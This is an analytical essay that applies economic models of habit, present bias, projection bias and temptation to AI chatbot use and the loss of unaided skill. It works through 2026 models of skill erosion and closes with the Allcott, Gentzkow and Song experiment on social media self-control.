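The harm from present bias depends heavily on whether people know they have it. Consider a programmer whose unaided skill has slipped. A refresher would take $50 worth of effort this week and save her $8 in every later week. She is mildly biased, giving everything after this week 80% of its proper weight. Waiting until next week makes the effort feel $10 smaller, and the $8 saving she would lose by waiting feels like only $6.40, so she puts the refresher off.

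If she is naive, she expects to do the job next week, but next week she reasons the same way. After a year she has lost $416 by putting off a job that would have cost her $50. If she foresees that she would keep putting it off, she counts the cost of the whole delay. A two-week delay would cost her $12.80 for the same $10 of relief, so she will accept a delay of one week at most.

Rabin and O'Donoghue prove a more general version of this result in *Doing It Now or Later*. A small present bias can severely harm only naive people when an activity has immediate costs, and only people who know about their bias when it has immediate rewards. In the second case, people who expect to give in later see less point in holding out now.

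O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences*, study a person who decides in each period whether to use an addictive good or abstain. Knowing that she has limited self-control can make her either more or less likely to use it. A student who is sure that he will have a chatbot write the rest of his essays, whatever he does today, has little reason to write today's himself. But if he thinks writing it will make him more willing to write the next one, he has an extra reason to do it.

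O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that in realistic conditions, self-control problems are likely to cause severe harm only when people are at least partly naive. Their analysis of a passing crisis shows why. Becker and Murphy suggested that a divorce could rationally lead to a lasting habit. Say that a divorce makes one year without a companion app $1,000 more painful than usual, that a year of abstaining removes the habit completely, and that β is 0.5 and δ is 0.9. O'Donoghue and Rabin's formulas then put an upper limit on the long-run loss that each kind of user can suffer:

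- A planner loses at most $1,000, because she always has the choice of going without the app and bearing the pain.
- A present-biased user who knows her bias loses at most $2,000.
- A naive user can lose as much as $11,000, because she takes up the app for one bad year and then puts off stopping in every year that follows.

A present-biased AI user who knows about her bias should want limits on her own use and may pay for them. A naive user should see no need for limits, underestimate her future use, and repeatedly make the same plan to cut down.

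People's responses to prices might also indicate whether they are naive. A naive smoker always expects to quit soon, so she cares little about prices in the distant future, and a permanent price rise affects her much like a temporary one. In the cigarette study by Becker, Grossman and Murphy, permanent price changes affected present smoking only 1.2 to 1.4 times as much as temporary ones. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, the ratio for a planner is at least 10, so they suggest that the smokers may have been naive. But a person in their model can only smoke or not smoke, which they admit exaggerates the contrast. In the AI example, where people choose their hours freely, the patient planner's ratio is also about 1.4, so the cigarette figures are weak evidence of naivete.

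### Projection bias

People can also make bad forecasts because they misjudge their future tastes. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), assume that people know which way their tastes will change but underestimate how far. In their model,

predicted satisfaction = (1 − α) × satisfaction with future tastes + α × satisfaction with today's tastes

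If α is 0, the forecast is correct. If α is 1, the person assumes that her tastes will not change at all.

Much of the evidence comes from studies of hunger and craving. In one experiment, office workers chose a snack to eat a week later, at a time of day when they would be hungry. Of those who were hungry when they chose, 78% picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 56% of those who had just had lunch. In another, heroin addicts valued an extra dose of a substitute drug, to be received five days later, almost twice as highly when asked just before that day's dose as when asked just after it.

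Projection bias leads a person to underestimate both how much using a habit-forming good will harm her later and how much she will come to want it. Loewenstein and colleagues regard the second error as especially damaging because it leads people to start using something that they plan to give up. Of high school students who smoked less than a cigarette a day, 15% thought they might be smoking in five years, but 42% were. Heavy smokers also underestimated their future smoking, though by less, so some of the error may be overconfidence about quitting rather than projection bias.

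Projection bias also makes people overreact to how they feel on a given day. Someone who has just spent a happy weekend with friends may delete her companion app, expecting to need it just as little on a lonely Wednesday. Someone delighted with a new assistant may buy a year's subscription on her first day. Members on a flat monthly fee at three New England health clubs made a similar mistake, paying about $17 a visit when they could have paid $10 without a membership.

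Naive present bias also leads people to underestimate their future use, so to distinguish it from projection bias, researchers need a case where the two predict opposite errors. Loewenstein and colleagues find one for saving, where the error from projection bias reverses when wealth is falling. For AI, the equivalent would be a heavy user whose habit is fading, perhaps because her employer has blocked the tool for three months. Projection bias should make her overestimate how much she will want the tool when the block ends, while naive present bias should still make her underestimate how much she will use it.

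A person with projection bias does not ask for limits, because she does not expect a problem. A realistic idea of how her tastes will change would help, but experience may not give her one that lasts. In a trading experiment, buyers gradually learned how attached sellers were to an object, then made the same mistake again when the object changed. Similarly, someone who has learned how attached she gets to one companion app may be just as surprised by how attached she gets to the next.

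### Use set off by cues

None of these models explains why a person who has not thought about a chatbot all evening picks up her phone as soon as it buzzes. In 2001 the economist David Laibson proposed that if a person has often used a good in the presence of some cue, the cue makes her want it more, as if she had a separate consumption stock for each cue. Laibson's consumer is still rational, because the cue actually makes the good more valuable to her and she plans which cues to expose herself to.

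Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, assume that addicts often use a drug by mistake, that experience with the drug makes them sensitive to the cues that trigger these mistakes, and that they understand this and manage it. An earlier version, *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain* (2002), explains that a cue changes how the brain represents the decision but not the person's underlying preferences. The outline *Bernheim and Rangel (2004) on Cues and Addiction* (2015) describes the result as a "hot" mode, in which the person takes the drug whatever their preferences and can want it without liking it.

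The two theories differ on what happens when a companion app messages its user at eleven at night. In Laibson's theory, the message makes a conversation more enjoyable, and she may be glad of it. In Bernheim and Rangel's theory, the message leads her to open the app although she would rather sleep, so her choice isn't evidence that the conversation benefited her. They judge her welfare by what she wants when no cue is affecting her.

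A provider could test whether cues affect use by sending messages at random times and checking whether use jumps. The messages would have to contain nothing useful, since even a perfect planner responds to a helpful reminder. A jump would show that cues matter but not that the extra use was a mistake. To investigate that, researchers could ask users whether they enjoyed the conversations that followed a message as much as the ones they started unprompted. They could also see whether users turn the messages off when doing so is easy.

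Bernheim and Rangel built their theory for substances that interfere with how the brain forecasts pleasure. It is an open question whether a notification can do anything similar, so applying their model to AI is more speculative than applying models of present bias.

### Temptation that people resist

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed in 2001 that temptation can hurt people who never give in to it, because resisting takes effort. In their theory, satisfaction depends on what a person chooses and also on the most tempting thing she could have chosen. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, sets out the formula:

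value of a set of options = the highest u + v among them − the highest v among them

Here u is what an option is worth to her when nothing else is available, and v is how tempting it is.

For example, a woman might plan to read a book this evening. Reading has a u of 10 and a v of 0, while chatting with an AI companion has a u of 4 and a v of 5. If both are available, she reads the book, because its u and v add up to 10 and those of chatting add up to 9. But the effort of resisting the app reduces the value of her evening from 10 to 5. If the app is locked, the evening is worth 10. The usage log is blank in both cases, although she is much better off with the lock.

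Present bias cannot explain why someone who expects to resist a temptation would want it locked away, since under present bias she would gain nothing from the lock. Toussaert tested in a laboratory whether such people exist. Participants did a dull task for pay and could give up some of their earnings to read a sensational story by someone else in the room. Before starting, they ranked three arrangements: no access to the story, a free choice, and having to take the story. Between 23% and 36% ranked no access first, the free choice second and having to take the story last, and virtually all of them expected to resist. When a random draw gave some of them the free choice anyway, only one read the story. Just 2.5% of participants had the preferences that standard models of present bias predict.

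Those proportions may not carry over to AI, since one story in one session is a mild temptation and involves no habit. But they make demand for limits harder to interpret. A user who wants a daily cap on her chatbot may expect to break her plan, or she may be tired of keeping to it. Researchers can distinguish the two by asking users who want a cap how much they would use the chatbot without one, then observing how much some of them use it when they don't get the cap.

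If resisting temptation takes effort, a limit on use may also help people who would have stayed below it anyway, and estimates based on excess use will miss this benefit. When economists apply the theory to addiction, they call a person compulsive if her choice differs from the one she would have committed to in advance, which is close to the clinical idea of impaired control. They call a good addictive if using it makes her more compulsive.

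### Mistakes or unusual tastes

All of these models let an economist say that a person has chosen badly, but the economist may be wrong. For example, a fourth user knows about the $6 cost and gives it full weight, but she enjoys AI more than the others do, so *a* hours are worth 13a − a²/2 dollars to her now. She also picks 7 hours, and her net gain is $24.50.

An observer who sees only hours of use cannot distinguish the enthusiast from the present-biased user. A rule that cut both to 4 hours would make the present-biased user $4.50 better off and the enthusiast $4.50 worse off. The rule's overall effect would depend on how many users of each kind there were. The risk of mistaking enthusiasts for present-biased users is probably greatest for companion apps, because many people who have never wanted to talk to a machine find it hard to believe that anyone could have good reasons to.

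In a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group in Washington, one writer also objects on principle to taxing people on behalf of their future selves, as Gruber and Köszegi argue for, calling it "a very disturbing government policy". He shares his future self's wish that he not smoke, but he wants to act on it by his own free choice.

Gruber and Köszegi judge a smoker's welfare by her long-run preferences, the ones she would use to vote today on a tax that starts tomorrow. They show that a small tax, with the revenue returned to her, benefits her by the standards she holds in every period, including the period in which she wants to smoke, because she loses very little by smoking slightly less now and gains from her restraint later. This is a good argument for taxing someone who is present-biased, but the tax does not help the enthusiast, who has no such conflict with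 herself and just pays more.

The best way to avoid this error is to rely on evidence from users themselves. If a user predicts that she will spend two hours and spends six, or asks for a limit and then overrides it, that is some evidence that her choices do not match her plans. Long hours alone are not evidence of a mismatch. Even a failed plan may not be a mistake, because people can change their minds for good reasons, and Loewenstein and colleagues warn against treating every change in behavior that their model predicts as harmful.

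O'Donoghue and Rabin recommend "cautious paternalism", which favors policies that help people who make mistakes and have very little effect on people who do not. An optional usage limit fits this description, because enthusiasts can ignore it and present-biased users who know about their bias can turn it on. But naive users and users with projection bias, who stand to lose the most, will see no reason to turn it on.

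## Models of AI use and the loss of skill

In the models described so far, past use makes the next use more attractive. Three models from 2026 focus instead on a person's unaided skill, since some experiments have found that people do worse on their own after relying on AI. Depending on the model, people might use AI in ways that leave them less skilled because the early gains are worth the later loss, because a manager thinks they are, because AI is tempting, or because they copy colleagues who seem to be doing well.

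### Lost skill as a consumption stock

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a worker who hands a share u of her work to AI and does the rest herself. If her unaided skill is S, she produces

output = (1 − u) × S + (A + mS − gu) × u

The first part is the work she does by hand. In the second part, A is what AI contributes regardless of who uses it, and m is how much the worker's skill adds to AI-assisted work. The last term, g, reduces the benefit of each further bit of delegation, because people hand over the easiest tasks first.

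A and m depend on how people use the software as well as on the software itself. When a chatbot drafts reports from a template, A is high and m is low, since a senior partner gets little more out of it than a first-year associate. When a consultant uses it to advise a client on strategy, A is low and m is high, because the chatbot offers little by itself but an experienced consultant knows what to ask it.

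Skill changes according to

dS/dt = k × (1 − u) × (F − S) − k × u × S

where F is the worker's full potential and k is the speed of both learning and forgetting. Work done by hand pulls her skill up toward F, and work handed to AI lets it decline toward zero. Put together, these produce the rule mentioned earlier, in which skill settles in proportion to the share of work still done by hand.

The equation closely resembles Becker and Murphy's. If L is the skill she has lost, F − S, then dL/dt = kFu − kL. AI use adds to the stock of lost skill, and the stock fades as she practices. Becker and Murphy's condition for a habit also applies. Each further unit of lost skill does the same harm as the one before, so the term H in their condition is zero, and past use raises present use whenever the pull is positive. The pull here is 1 − m, because losing a unit of skill reduces her output by a full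 unit when she works by hand but only by m when she works with AI.

If m is below 1, a worker who loses skill therefore delegates more, which reduces her skill further. If m is above 1, she delegates less and her skill recovers. Caosun and Aral prove the same pattern in a different way. If m is exactly 1, her use of AI does not depend on her skill. She still comes to depend on AI, because she would lose more than before by doing without it, but she does not form a habit in the economic sense.

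### A loss chosen knowingly

Suppose that m, full skill, A and g all equal 1. The learning rate is 0.3 a year and the worker discounts the future at 0.1 a year. Without AI she produces 1 a year, which is worth 1/0.1 = 10 over her lifetime.

A unit of skill is worth 2.5 to her, because its value shrinks by 0.1 a year through discounting and 0.3 through fading, and 1/0.4 = 2.5. Handing over all her work would reduce her skill at a rate of 0.3 a year, so each unit of delegation reduces her future output by 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75. The gain from delegating a little more is 1 − 2u. She delegates until this gain equals the loss, at u = 0.125, or an eighth of her work.

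Her output rises at once from 1 to about 1.11. As her skill then falls toward 0.875, her output declines, dropping below 1 after about seven years and settling at 0.984. On the day she adopts AI, her lifetime value rises from 10 to about 10.16, because the years of higher output come first. Once her skill has settled, the value of the years ahead is about 9.84, less than the 10 it would have been if she had never adopted AI.

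Caosun and Aral call this steady-state loss. A worker who foresees all of this still adopts AI, so warning her would change nothing. She would also keep using AI once the loss arrived, because going back to working by hand would then be worth only about 9.69 to her, given that it takes 2.3 years to regain half of the lost skill. She accepts worse later years in exchange for better early ones, unlike the planner in the rational addiction example, who was better off than a non-user in every year of use.

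Whether there is a loss depends on how much AI contributes. Caosun and Aral divide jobs into five regions. The last column of the table gives the range of A for each region, holding the rest of the example fixed.

| AI use | Long-run position compared with no AI | Caosun and Aral's example | Range of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Same | Plumbing | Up to 0.75 |
| Partial | Worse | Entry-level financial analysis with AI drafting | 0.75 to 1.25 |
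| Partial | Better | Experienced doctors with diagnostic AI | 1.25 to 2.75 |
| Full | Worse | Customer service scripting | Does not occur |
| Full | Better | Data entry | Above 2.75 |

Full automation can lower performance only if returns diminish more slowly. If g is 0.15, a worker hands over everything once A reaches 1.05, but AI does the job less well than she used to until A passes 1.15. The job examples are illustrations, and nobody has measured A or m for them. As a rough test for m, Caosun and Aral suggest checking whether experienced workers use a tool more than juniors do on the same task. If they do, the tool probably rewards skill.

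### When the employer chooses

Many workers do not decide how much AI they use. An employer may require the tool, set targets that nobody can meet without it, or arrange the work so that delegating is the easiest way to do it. A manager who expects to move on in a few years benefits from the early rise in output and leaves before the decline, while the workers are left with weaker skills for the rest of their careers.

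The next table uses the same example, but someone else makes the choice. It assumes that the worker's pay follows her output and that she still discounts at 0.1.

| Discount rate of the person choosing | Share of work given to AI | Worker's eventual skill | Eventual output | Lifetime value to the worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.5% | 0.875 | 0.98 | 10.16 |
| 0.3 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.94 | 10.00 |
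| 0.5 | 31% | 0.69 | 0.90 | 9.80 |
| 1.0 | 38% | 0.62 | 0.85 | 9.48 |

If the manager's discount rate is above 0.3, the worker's lifetime welfare, by her own reckoning, is lower than it would have been without AI. Caosun and Aral use the term "augmentation trap" only for this outcome. They equate a discount rate of 0.33 with a manager who expects to stay for three years. That rate barely creates a trap here, since the worker's lifetime value would be 9.97. In this example, the worker is seriously harmed only if the manager looks little more than a year or two ahead.

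Even a patient manager can harm a worker whose skill is also useful outside the job. The worker may want that skill for side projects or to get hired elsewhere, and her employer has no reason to consider either. In the example, the manager who discounts at 0.1 leaves the worker worse off if each unit of skill is worth more than about a sixth as much to her outside the job as inside it.

Caosun and Aral prove that a worker who chooses for herself never falls into the trap, because she could have chosen not to use AI. This repeats the rational addiction argument and shares its weakness, since a present-biased worker undervalues her future skills just as a short-sighted manager would. Caosun and Aral acknowledge that a worker chasing a promotion may also delegate more than is good for her career.

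A firm could test Caosun and Aral's account of managers by randomly assigning some managers to bonuses based on this quarter's output and others to bonuses based on several years' results. They predict heavier AI use and greater loss of skill under the short-term bonuses, but only in jobs near the loss region. If the difference were the same in every job, something other than their mechanism would be causing it.

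Their model has one firm and one worker, which leaves out competition for staff. *Managing the Human Fallback* adds it for the case where workers' unaided output is below AI's. When workers cannot leave, the firm keeps its least-skilled people most involved in the work, because they have the most to learn and it may need them if AI fails. When workers can leave and firms cannot outbid each other on pay, firms can attract them with jobs that build skill. Such jobs appeal most to workers whose skill is already close to AI's level, so the firm may shift its effort from the least skilled workers to the most skilled, and competition may do little for beginners. If workers care little about what a job teaches them, however, the chance that they will leave only makes the firm less willing to train them.

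### Beginners and experts

When m is below 1, losing skill leads to more delegation. Caosun and Aral argue that this loop can permanently split a workforce into workers above a threshold skill level, who reach their full potential, and workers below it, who lose all their skill. The threshold is an unstable steady state, like the one in Becker and Murphy's model.

The paper's example values do not produce the split they are meant to illustrate. With full skill of 5, A of 2.5, g of 1, and learning and discount rates of 0.1, a beginner who uses AI for everything gets a lifetime value of 15, but she would get 25 by practicing unaided.

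The idea also holds with other numbers. Suppose full skill is 1, AI doing the whole job produces 0.6 plus 0.3 times the worker's skill, and both rates are still 0.1. A worker can either hand the whole job to AI permanently or never use it. A beginner with no skill gets 6 from handing over the job and 5 from learning it, while an expert gets 7.5 from handing it over and 10 from working unaided. The two choices are equally good for a worker with about 0.29 of full skill.

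A manager who discounts at 0.33 would put the break-even point at about 0.68. A worker with half of full skill would therefore become an expert if she made the choice, but lose all her skill if the manager made it. The same difference in patience matters much more here than in the skill-neutral case, where it raised AI use from 12.5% to about 26% and left the worker with about three-quarters of her skill.

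*Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about who loses. In its model, a person's output is her unaided skill multiplied by a factor that depends on AI, so skilled people gain the most from AI, use it the most and lose skill the fastest. Under some conditions, they end up less skilled than people who started with less skill. The model also implies that someone with no skill gains nothing from AI, which is hard to believe of a translation tool, for example.

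Meng also adds a second stock, the "cognitive debt" of work that a person has produced with AI and could not reproduce, check or correct alone. The debt grows as if it bore interest and does harm when AI fails. Users judge the risk of failure from how often they have seen it happen. Suppose a user initially expects a 30% chance of failure in each period and lowers that estimate by 5% of its value after each period without a failure. After fourteen such periods, her estimate is below 15%. She therefore relies on AI more, even as the harm a failure would do her grows. The worker in Caosun and Aral's model loses skill knowingly, whereas Meng's user misjudges the danger, so better information about failures would help her.

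### Temptation from an option that goes unused

In *Taking the Easy Way Out*, Fudenberg and Levine (2026) show how AI could harm a junior researcher who never uses it. As in the temptation models described earlier, resisting an attractive option takes effort. In Becker and Murphy's model, by contrast, an extra option can never do harm, because the planner can ignore it. Fudenberg and Levine's model also includes a skill that the researcher can acquire only by working unaided.

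In each period, the researcher chooses between a short project, which pays 1 right away if it succeeds, and a long project, which pays more but only in the next period. She can do either one herself or have AI do it. AI is more likely to succeed than an unskilled person, but she learns nothing from its work. Her payoff in each period is

pay now − w × (best pay available now − pay now)² + discounted pay later

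where pay means expected pay. The middle term is the cost of self-control. It depends on the gap between the best immediate pay she could have had and what she takes, and w measures how hard she finds it to resist.

Suppose she succeeds 40% of the time unaided and AI succeeds 80% of the time. Success on the long project is worth 1.5 after discounting, and w is 0.6. Without AI, the short project is worth 0.4 to her. The long project is worth 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, minus 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.096 for resisting the short one, which leaves 0.504, so she chooses the long project.

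When AI becomes available, the best immediate pay rises to 0.8, and both kinds of unaided work become harder to stick with.

| Option | AI not available | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Short project, unaided | 0.400 | 0.304 |
| Long project, unaided | 0.504 | 0.216 |
| Short project, done by AI | – | 0.800 |
| Long project, done by AI | – | 0.816 |

The options with AI look far better but leave her unskilled. If she works unaided for one period, she becomes skilled, then succeeds and earns 1 in every later period. With a discount factor of 0.9, this period gets a tenth of the weight and all later periods together get nine-tenths. Working unaided on the short project is therefore worth 0.1 × 0.304 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.930 on average, compared with 0.816 for using AI indefinitely. She turns AI down, but also gives up the long project she would have done if AI did not exist. Her average value without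 AI would have been 0.950.

Fudenberg and Levine call this change reversal. It is one of four effects in their model.

| Effect | What she would do without AI | What she does when AI is available |
|---|---|---|
| Blowing off | The long project, unaided | Has AI do the long project |
| Discouragement | The long project, unaided | Has AI do the short project |
| Reversal | The long project, unaided | The short project, unaided |
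| Encouragement | Remains unskilled | Works unaided and becomes skilled |

Blowing off and discouragement happen to impatient people. If the discount factor in the example is 0.7 and the long project is still worth 1.5, the researcher has AI do the long project and never becomes skilled. If w also rises to 0.8, she has AI do the short project instead.

AI can also encourage people to learn a skill while leaving them worse off. A skilled researcher can earn 1 immediately at any time, so she has more temptation to resist when she works on a long project. Suppose the long project pays 4 after discounting and w is 3.6. Without AI, an unskilled researcher is better off staying unskilled, which is worth 1.024 a period, than becoming skilled, which is worth 1. AI makes remaining unskilled more tempting too, and the best unskilled option is then worth only 0.896. With a discount factor of 0.95, she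 now prefers to learn, which is worth about 0.941, less than the 1.024 she had before AI. The effect requires long projects to pay several times as much as short ones, so it may be rare, but it means that a rise in training after AI arrives does not prove that people have benefited.

The reversal depends on self-control becoming disproportionately harder as the temptation grows. In the example, AI adds 0.4 to what the researcher gives up by doing either project unaided. She was giving up nothing on the short project before, and the extra 0.4 lowers its value by 0.096. She was already giving up 0.4 on the long project, and the same addition lowers its value by 0.288, which puts the short project ahead. If the cost of self-control rose in proportion to what she gives up, AI would lower the value of both projects by the same amount and the long project would remain ahead. Gul and Pesendorfer's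 theory has proportional costs, so a tempting option that a person doesn't choose can make them worse off but cannot change which of the other options they choose.

Nobody has measured how much harder AI becomes to resist as its appeal grows, but an experiment could test reversal directly by giving a random half of a group of trainees access to an assistant and comparing how many in each half start long projects. If fewer trainees with access started long projects, and the others with access switched to short ones without opening the assistant, neither rational addiction nor ordinary present bias would easily explain the result.

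### A profession that cannot go back

People also learn from one another whether AI is worth using. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population in which each person either works by hand and earns an amount equal to their skill, or uses AI and earns a fixed benefit b. Skill rises toward 1 with practice and falls toward 0 with AI use. From time to time, each person looks at a randomly chosen colleague who works the other way and may copy them. The more the colleague earns, the more likely the person is to switch, but they do not work out what they would earn themselves after switching.

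In a population of experts, everyone earns 1. A lone AI user earns b, so AI spreads only if b is above 1. In a population that has relied on AI for years, a lone person who goes back to working by hand has no skill and earns almost nothing at first. Her skill grows until she gives up, which may happen at any time. Anyone she converts also starts with no skill. Working by hand spreads only if each such person converts more than one other before giving up, which happens if her average skill while she persists is higher than b.

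Lambiotte calculates where this happens for skills that adjust at a fifth of the rate at which people reconsider. The average skill of people who go back is about 0.32 at the break-even point. The population adopts AI when b rises above 1 but returns only when b falls below about 0.32. Between these thresholds, it can remain in either state. Without skill loss, both thresholds would be 1.

A temporary price cut can therefore have a lasting effect. In Lambiotte's simulations, b starts at 0.6, where a population of experts mostly works by hand. It rises to 1.2 for a while, as it might if a provider cut its prices, and then returns to 0.6. If people reconsider once a week, a boost of 15 weeks has no lasting effect. After 16 weeks, the population stays with AI in 30% of the simulations, and after 17 weeks in all of them. In these simulations, people choose at random between the two ways of working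 2% of the time, which narrows the range of b where both states can last to 0.48–0.82.

The locked-in population is worse off, since everyone earns 0.6 and could earn 1. But at these speeds, a person who went back to working by hand would earn more than 0.6 within five weeks and make up all her lost earnings after about eleven. Anyone who looked a few months ahead would switch. People are trapped here because they copy others without looking ahead, so the example is closer to projection bias than to rational addiction. It may describe students choosing study methods better than it describes a firm that can plan for retraining.

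Average skill also does not reliably predict whether a population will return to working without AI. Lambiotte started every simulation with 70% of people using AI and the same average skill. Some populations returned to working by hand and others ended up with everyone using AI, depending on who had the skill. A unit of skill had about three times as much influence on the outcome if it belonged to someone working by hand rather than an AI user, whose skill keeps fading until they switch to working by hand. A profession that wanted to keep the option of going back would therefore do better to have some members who always work without AI than to rely on the skill its AI users still have.

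Lock-in is weaker if AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce it, for example because it starts to look alike. If this loss reaches 0.3 when everyone uses AI, the population returns once b falls below 0.62 instead of 0.32.

### If AI keeps improving

Caosun and Aral hold the quality of AI (A) constant, and their results are sensitive to this assumption. In the worked example, the worker's output takes about seven years to fall below its old level. If A rose from 1 to 1.5 during that time, she would eventually delegate 37.5% of her work, and her output would settle at about 1.05, above where it started, so she would avoid the long-run loss. But losing access to AI would hurt her more, because her unaided skill would settle at 0.625 instead of 0.875.

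Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) show in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* that better AI can reduce output. When AI does more of the work, people put in less effort and so learn less, and the resulting loss of skill can lower output by more than AI raises it. The paper's general result requires skills that fade quickly, so it fits a recently learned programming library better than basic arithmetic.

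Output can also fall without any loss of skill, because people often have to decide how hard to work before they know whether AI has done the job properly. Suppose a beginner can produce 1 unit of output by hand, and avoiding that effort is worth 0.5 units to her. She can instead leave the job to an AI that produces either 1 unit or nothing. If the AI works less than half the time, she does the job herself and output is 1. Once it works slightly more than half the time, she leaves the job to it, and average output drops to just over 0.5. Her choice is sensible because she saves the effort, but an employer who pays her a fixed wage loses almost half the output. In this example, output returns to 1 only when the AI is fully reliable.

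Meng assumes that AI gets worse as people rely on it more, because new models train on the output of old ones and fewer people can catch their errors. So far, though, AI has improved as its use has spread. Improvement would speed up the process described in Meng's argument about quiet periods, since better AI leads people to delegate more.

### How fast skills come back

Caosun and Aral use a single rate for learning and forgetting, while Lambiotte uses separate rates. In Lambiotte's model, the speed of relearning sets the point at which a population will go back to working by hand. Doubling that speed raises the point from 0.32 to 0.49. The speed of forgetting has no effect on this point, but it determines how long a price cut must last to lock people in. This took 37 weeks at the slowest rate of forgetting Lambiotte tried and 11 weeks at the fastest.

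People regain half of a lost skill in three to four weeks in Lambiotte's illustration, but in 2.3 years in Caosun and Aral's example. If skills returned at Caosun and Aral's speed and people still reconsidered every week, Lambiotte's population would go back to working without AI only if the benefit of AI fell to about 0.01. Lock-in would then be close to permanent, and looking ahead would do much less to undo it, since going back would mean years of lower earnings.

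Neither speed comes from data on AI users. A student who never learned to program would have to learn from scratch rather than relearn, so experiments on experienced workers could underestimate how hard it is to reverse her dependence on AI.

### Whether unaided skill stays valuable

The worked example sets m to 1, so a unit of skill adds a full unit to output every year, however much the worker delegates and however good AI becomes. Losing skill therefore lowers output substantially. If AI did the whole job, a unit of skill would add only 0.3 with m at 0.3. With m at zero, skill would matter only when AI was unavailable, so with an AI that failed 1% of the time, a unit of skill would add about 0.01 on average.

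Fudenberg and Levine assume that a skilled researcher always succeeds and that AI sometimes fails. If AI succeeded as often as she did, she would gain nothing by becoming skilled and would be right to blow off learning. *Managing the Human Fallback* assumes that AI already outperforms workers, but in its model their skill still has value as a backup and in the job market. The need for a backup shrinks as AI becomes more reliable. Even so, a firm may involve its workers most when reliability is middling, because they learn best from a system that mostly works but sometimes fails.

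Skill is also useful for checking AI's work. According to *Managing the Human Fallback*, AI generates about three-quarters of Google's new code and engineers approve it. As long as engineers catch errors that AI misses, their skill becomes more valuable as the amount of code to check grows. If AI also becomes better than engineers at checking, that value disappears too, and a programmer who can no longer write code by hand may have lost little that an employer would pay for.

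Caosun and Aral also note that they count only the skills that AI use wears away. A programmer who delegates routine code may forget the details of a language while getting better at designing systems and judging what AI produces. If the new skills last, she could be better off even in a job Caosun and Aral classify as a long-run loss. To test this, a study would have to follow the same workers over several years and measure both what they can do without AI and what they have learned to do with it.

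## Experiments on habit and self-control, from social media to chatbots

No one seems to have fitted the models described so far to data on AI users, but economists have fitted one to social media use. The experiment in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measured habit and self-control separately. Records of hours alone are not enough to separate the two, because they look the same for an enthusiast and a present-biased user.

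In the spring of 2020, the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones, through advertisements that did not mention phone use. Participants installed an app that recorded what was on their screens. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, so "social media" here includes some ordinary browsing. Participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these apps combined.

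### Two treatments and a forecast

The researchers offered a random quarter of the participants a bonus of about $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over a three-week period. They told these participants about the bonus three weeks before the period began.

Independently of the bonus, a randomly chosen 60% of participants got an optional tool for setting daily time limits on any app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so people were deciding about tomorrow's use, not today's. When the time ran out, the app closed. Four in five of these participants could get more time only after a delay of two to 20 minutes, or not at all.

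Participants also forecast their use after seeing how much they had used the apps in the previous three weeks. They had a chance to earn up to $5 if a forecast came within 15 minutes a day of their actual use.

| What the researchers measured | Result, minutes a day | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Change in use while the bonus was running | −56 | Response to price |
| Change in the first and second three weeks after the bonus | −19, then −12 | Strength of the habit and how fast it fades |
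| Change between the announcement and the start of the bonus | −5 | Whether people act on the habit in advance |
| Change in use among people offered limits | −22 | Temptation |
| Actual use minus forecast, with no bonus or limits | +6 | Naivete |

The first result can be used to convert minutes of use into dollars. During the bonus, people lost $2.50 in earnings for each hour they spent on the apps, and they used the apps 56 minutes less a day. At that rate, cutting use by a full hour a day would take a bonus of $2.68 an hour.

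The evidence of habit comes from the weeks after the bonus ended. People were no longer paid to cut down, but they still used the apps 19 minutes less than the comparison group, about a third of the earlier reduction. If the consumption stock faded completely within three weeks, the reduction over the next three weeks would have been a third of 19, or about 6 minutes. It was 12 minutes, which implies that about 30% of the stock survives each three-week period.

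The wait for the bonus resembles the test proposed earlier for AI, in which a provider warns users that their allowance will shrink. Allcott and colleagues calculate that people who took full account of their habit would have cut their use by about 16 minutes a day before the bonus began. Participants cut 2 minutes a day in the second half of the wait. They cut more in the first half, but someone planning ahead would cut more in the second, and the bonus group was already using the apps slightly less before the announcement.

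These participants were aware of the habit and predicted almost correctly how the bonus would affect their later use, but they behaved as if they had made no such prediction. Allcott and colleagues treat this as a form of projection bias, although people with projection bias usually get the prediction wrong too.

The limits can be used to estimate temptation. Of the people who had the tool, 89% at some point set a limit that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had one in the last weeks of the experiment. Their use fell by 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks. At $2.68 an hour, that is worth $1.09, so people behave as if an hour on the apps were worth $1.09 more when they are about to open them than it seemed in advance. This temptation has the same effect in the model as present bias.

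People were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, which suggests they were somewhat aware of their self-control problems. Their forecasts suggest this too, since they underestimated their use by only about 4%. The same conversion into dollars implies that they foresaw about three-quarters of the temptation.

### How 16 percent becomes 31 percent

Over the whole experiment, the limits cut use by 16%. The better-known estimate, that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, also counts the habit that overuse builds up. In the model, one extra minute a day adds 0.34 minutes directly in the next three weeks, 0.10 in the three weeks after that, and smaller amounts later, for a total of 0.49. Once use is steady, the minutes due to self-control problems are therefore

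total = 24.3 + 0.49 × total

which gives about 48 minutes a day, or 31% of 153.

The experiment itself gives some reason to doubt this figure. According to the model, the effect of the limits should have grown as people's habits faded, from 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks to about 41 in the last three. Instead it shrank, and was 19 minutes in the final week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that people lost some of their motivation, or that habits respond differently to limits than to prices.

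The estimate may also be too low, because it assumes that the limits removed all temptation, although people often gave themselves more time. Most of the alternative methods the researchers tried also gave higher figures. The 16% effect was observed, while the 31% is a projection from a model that had the wrong direction of change over those 12 weeks.

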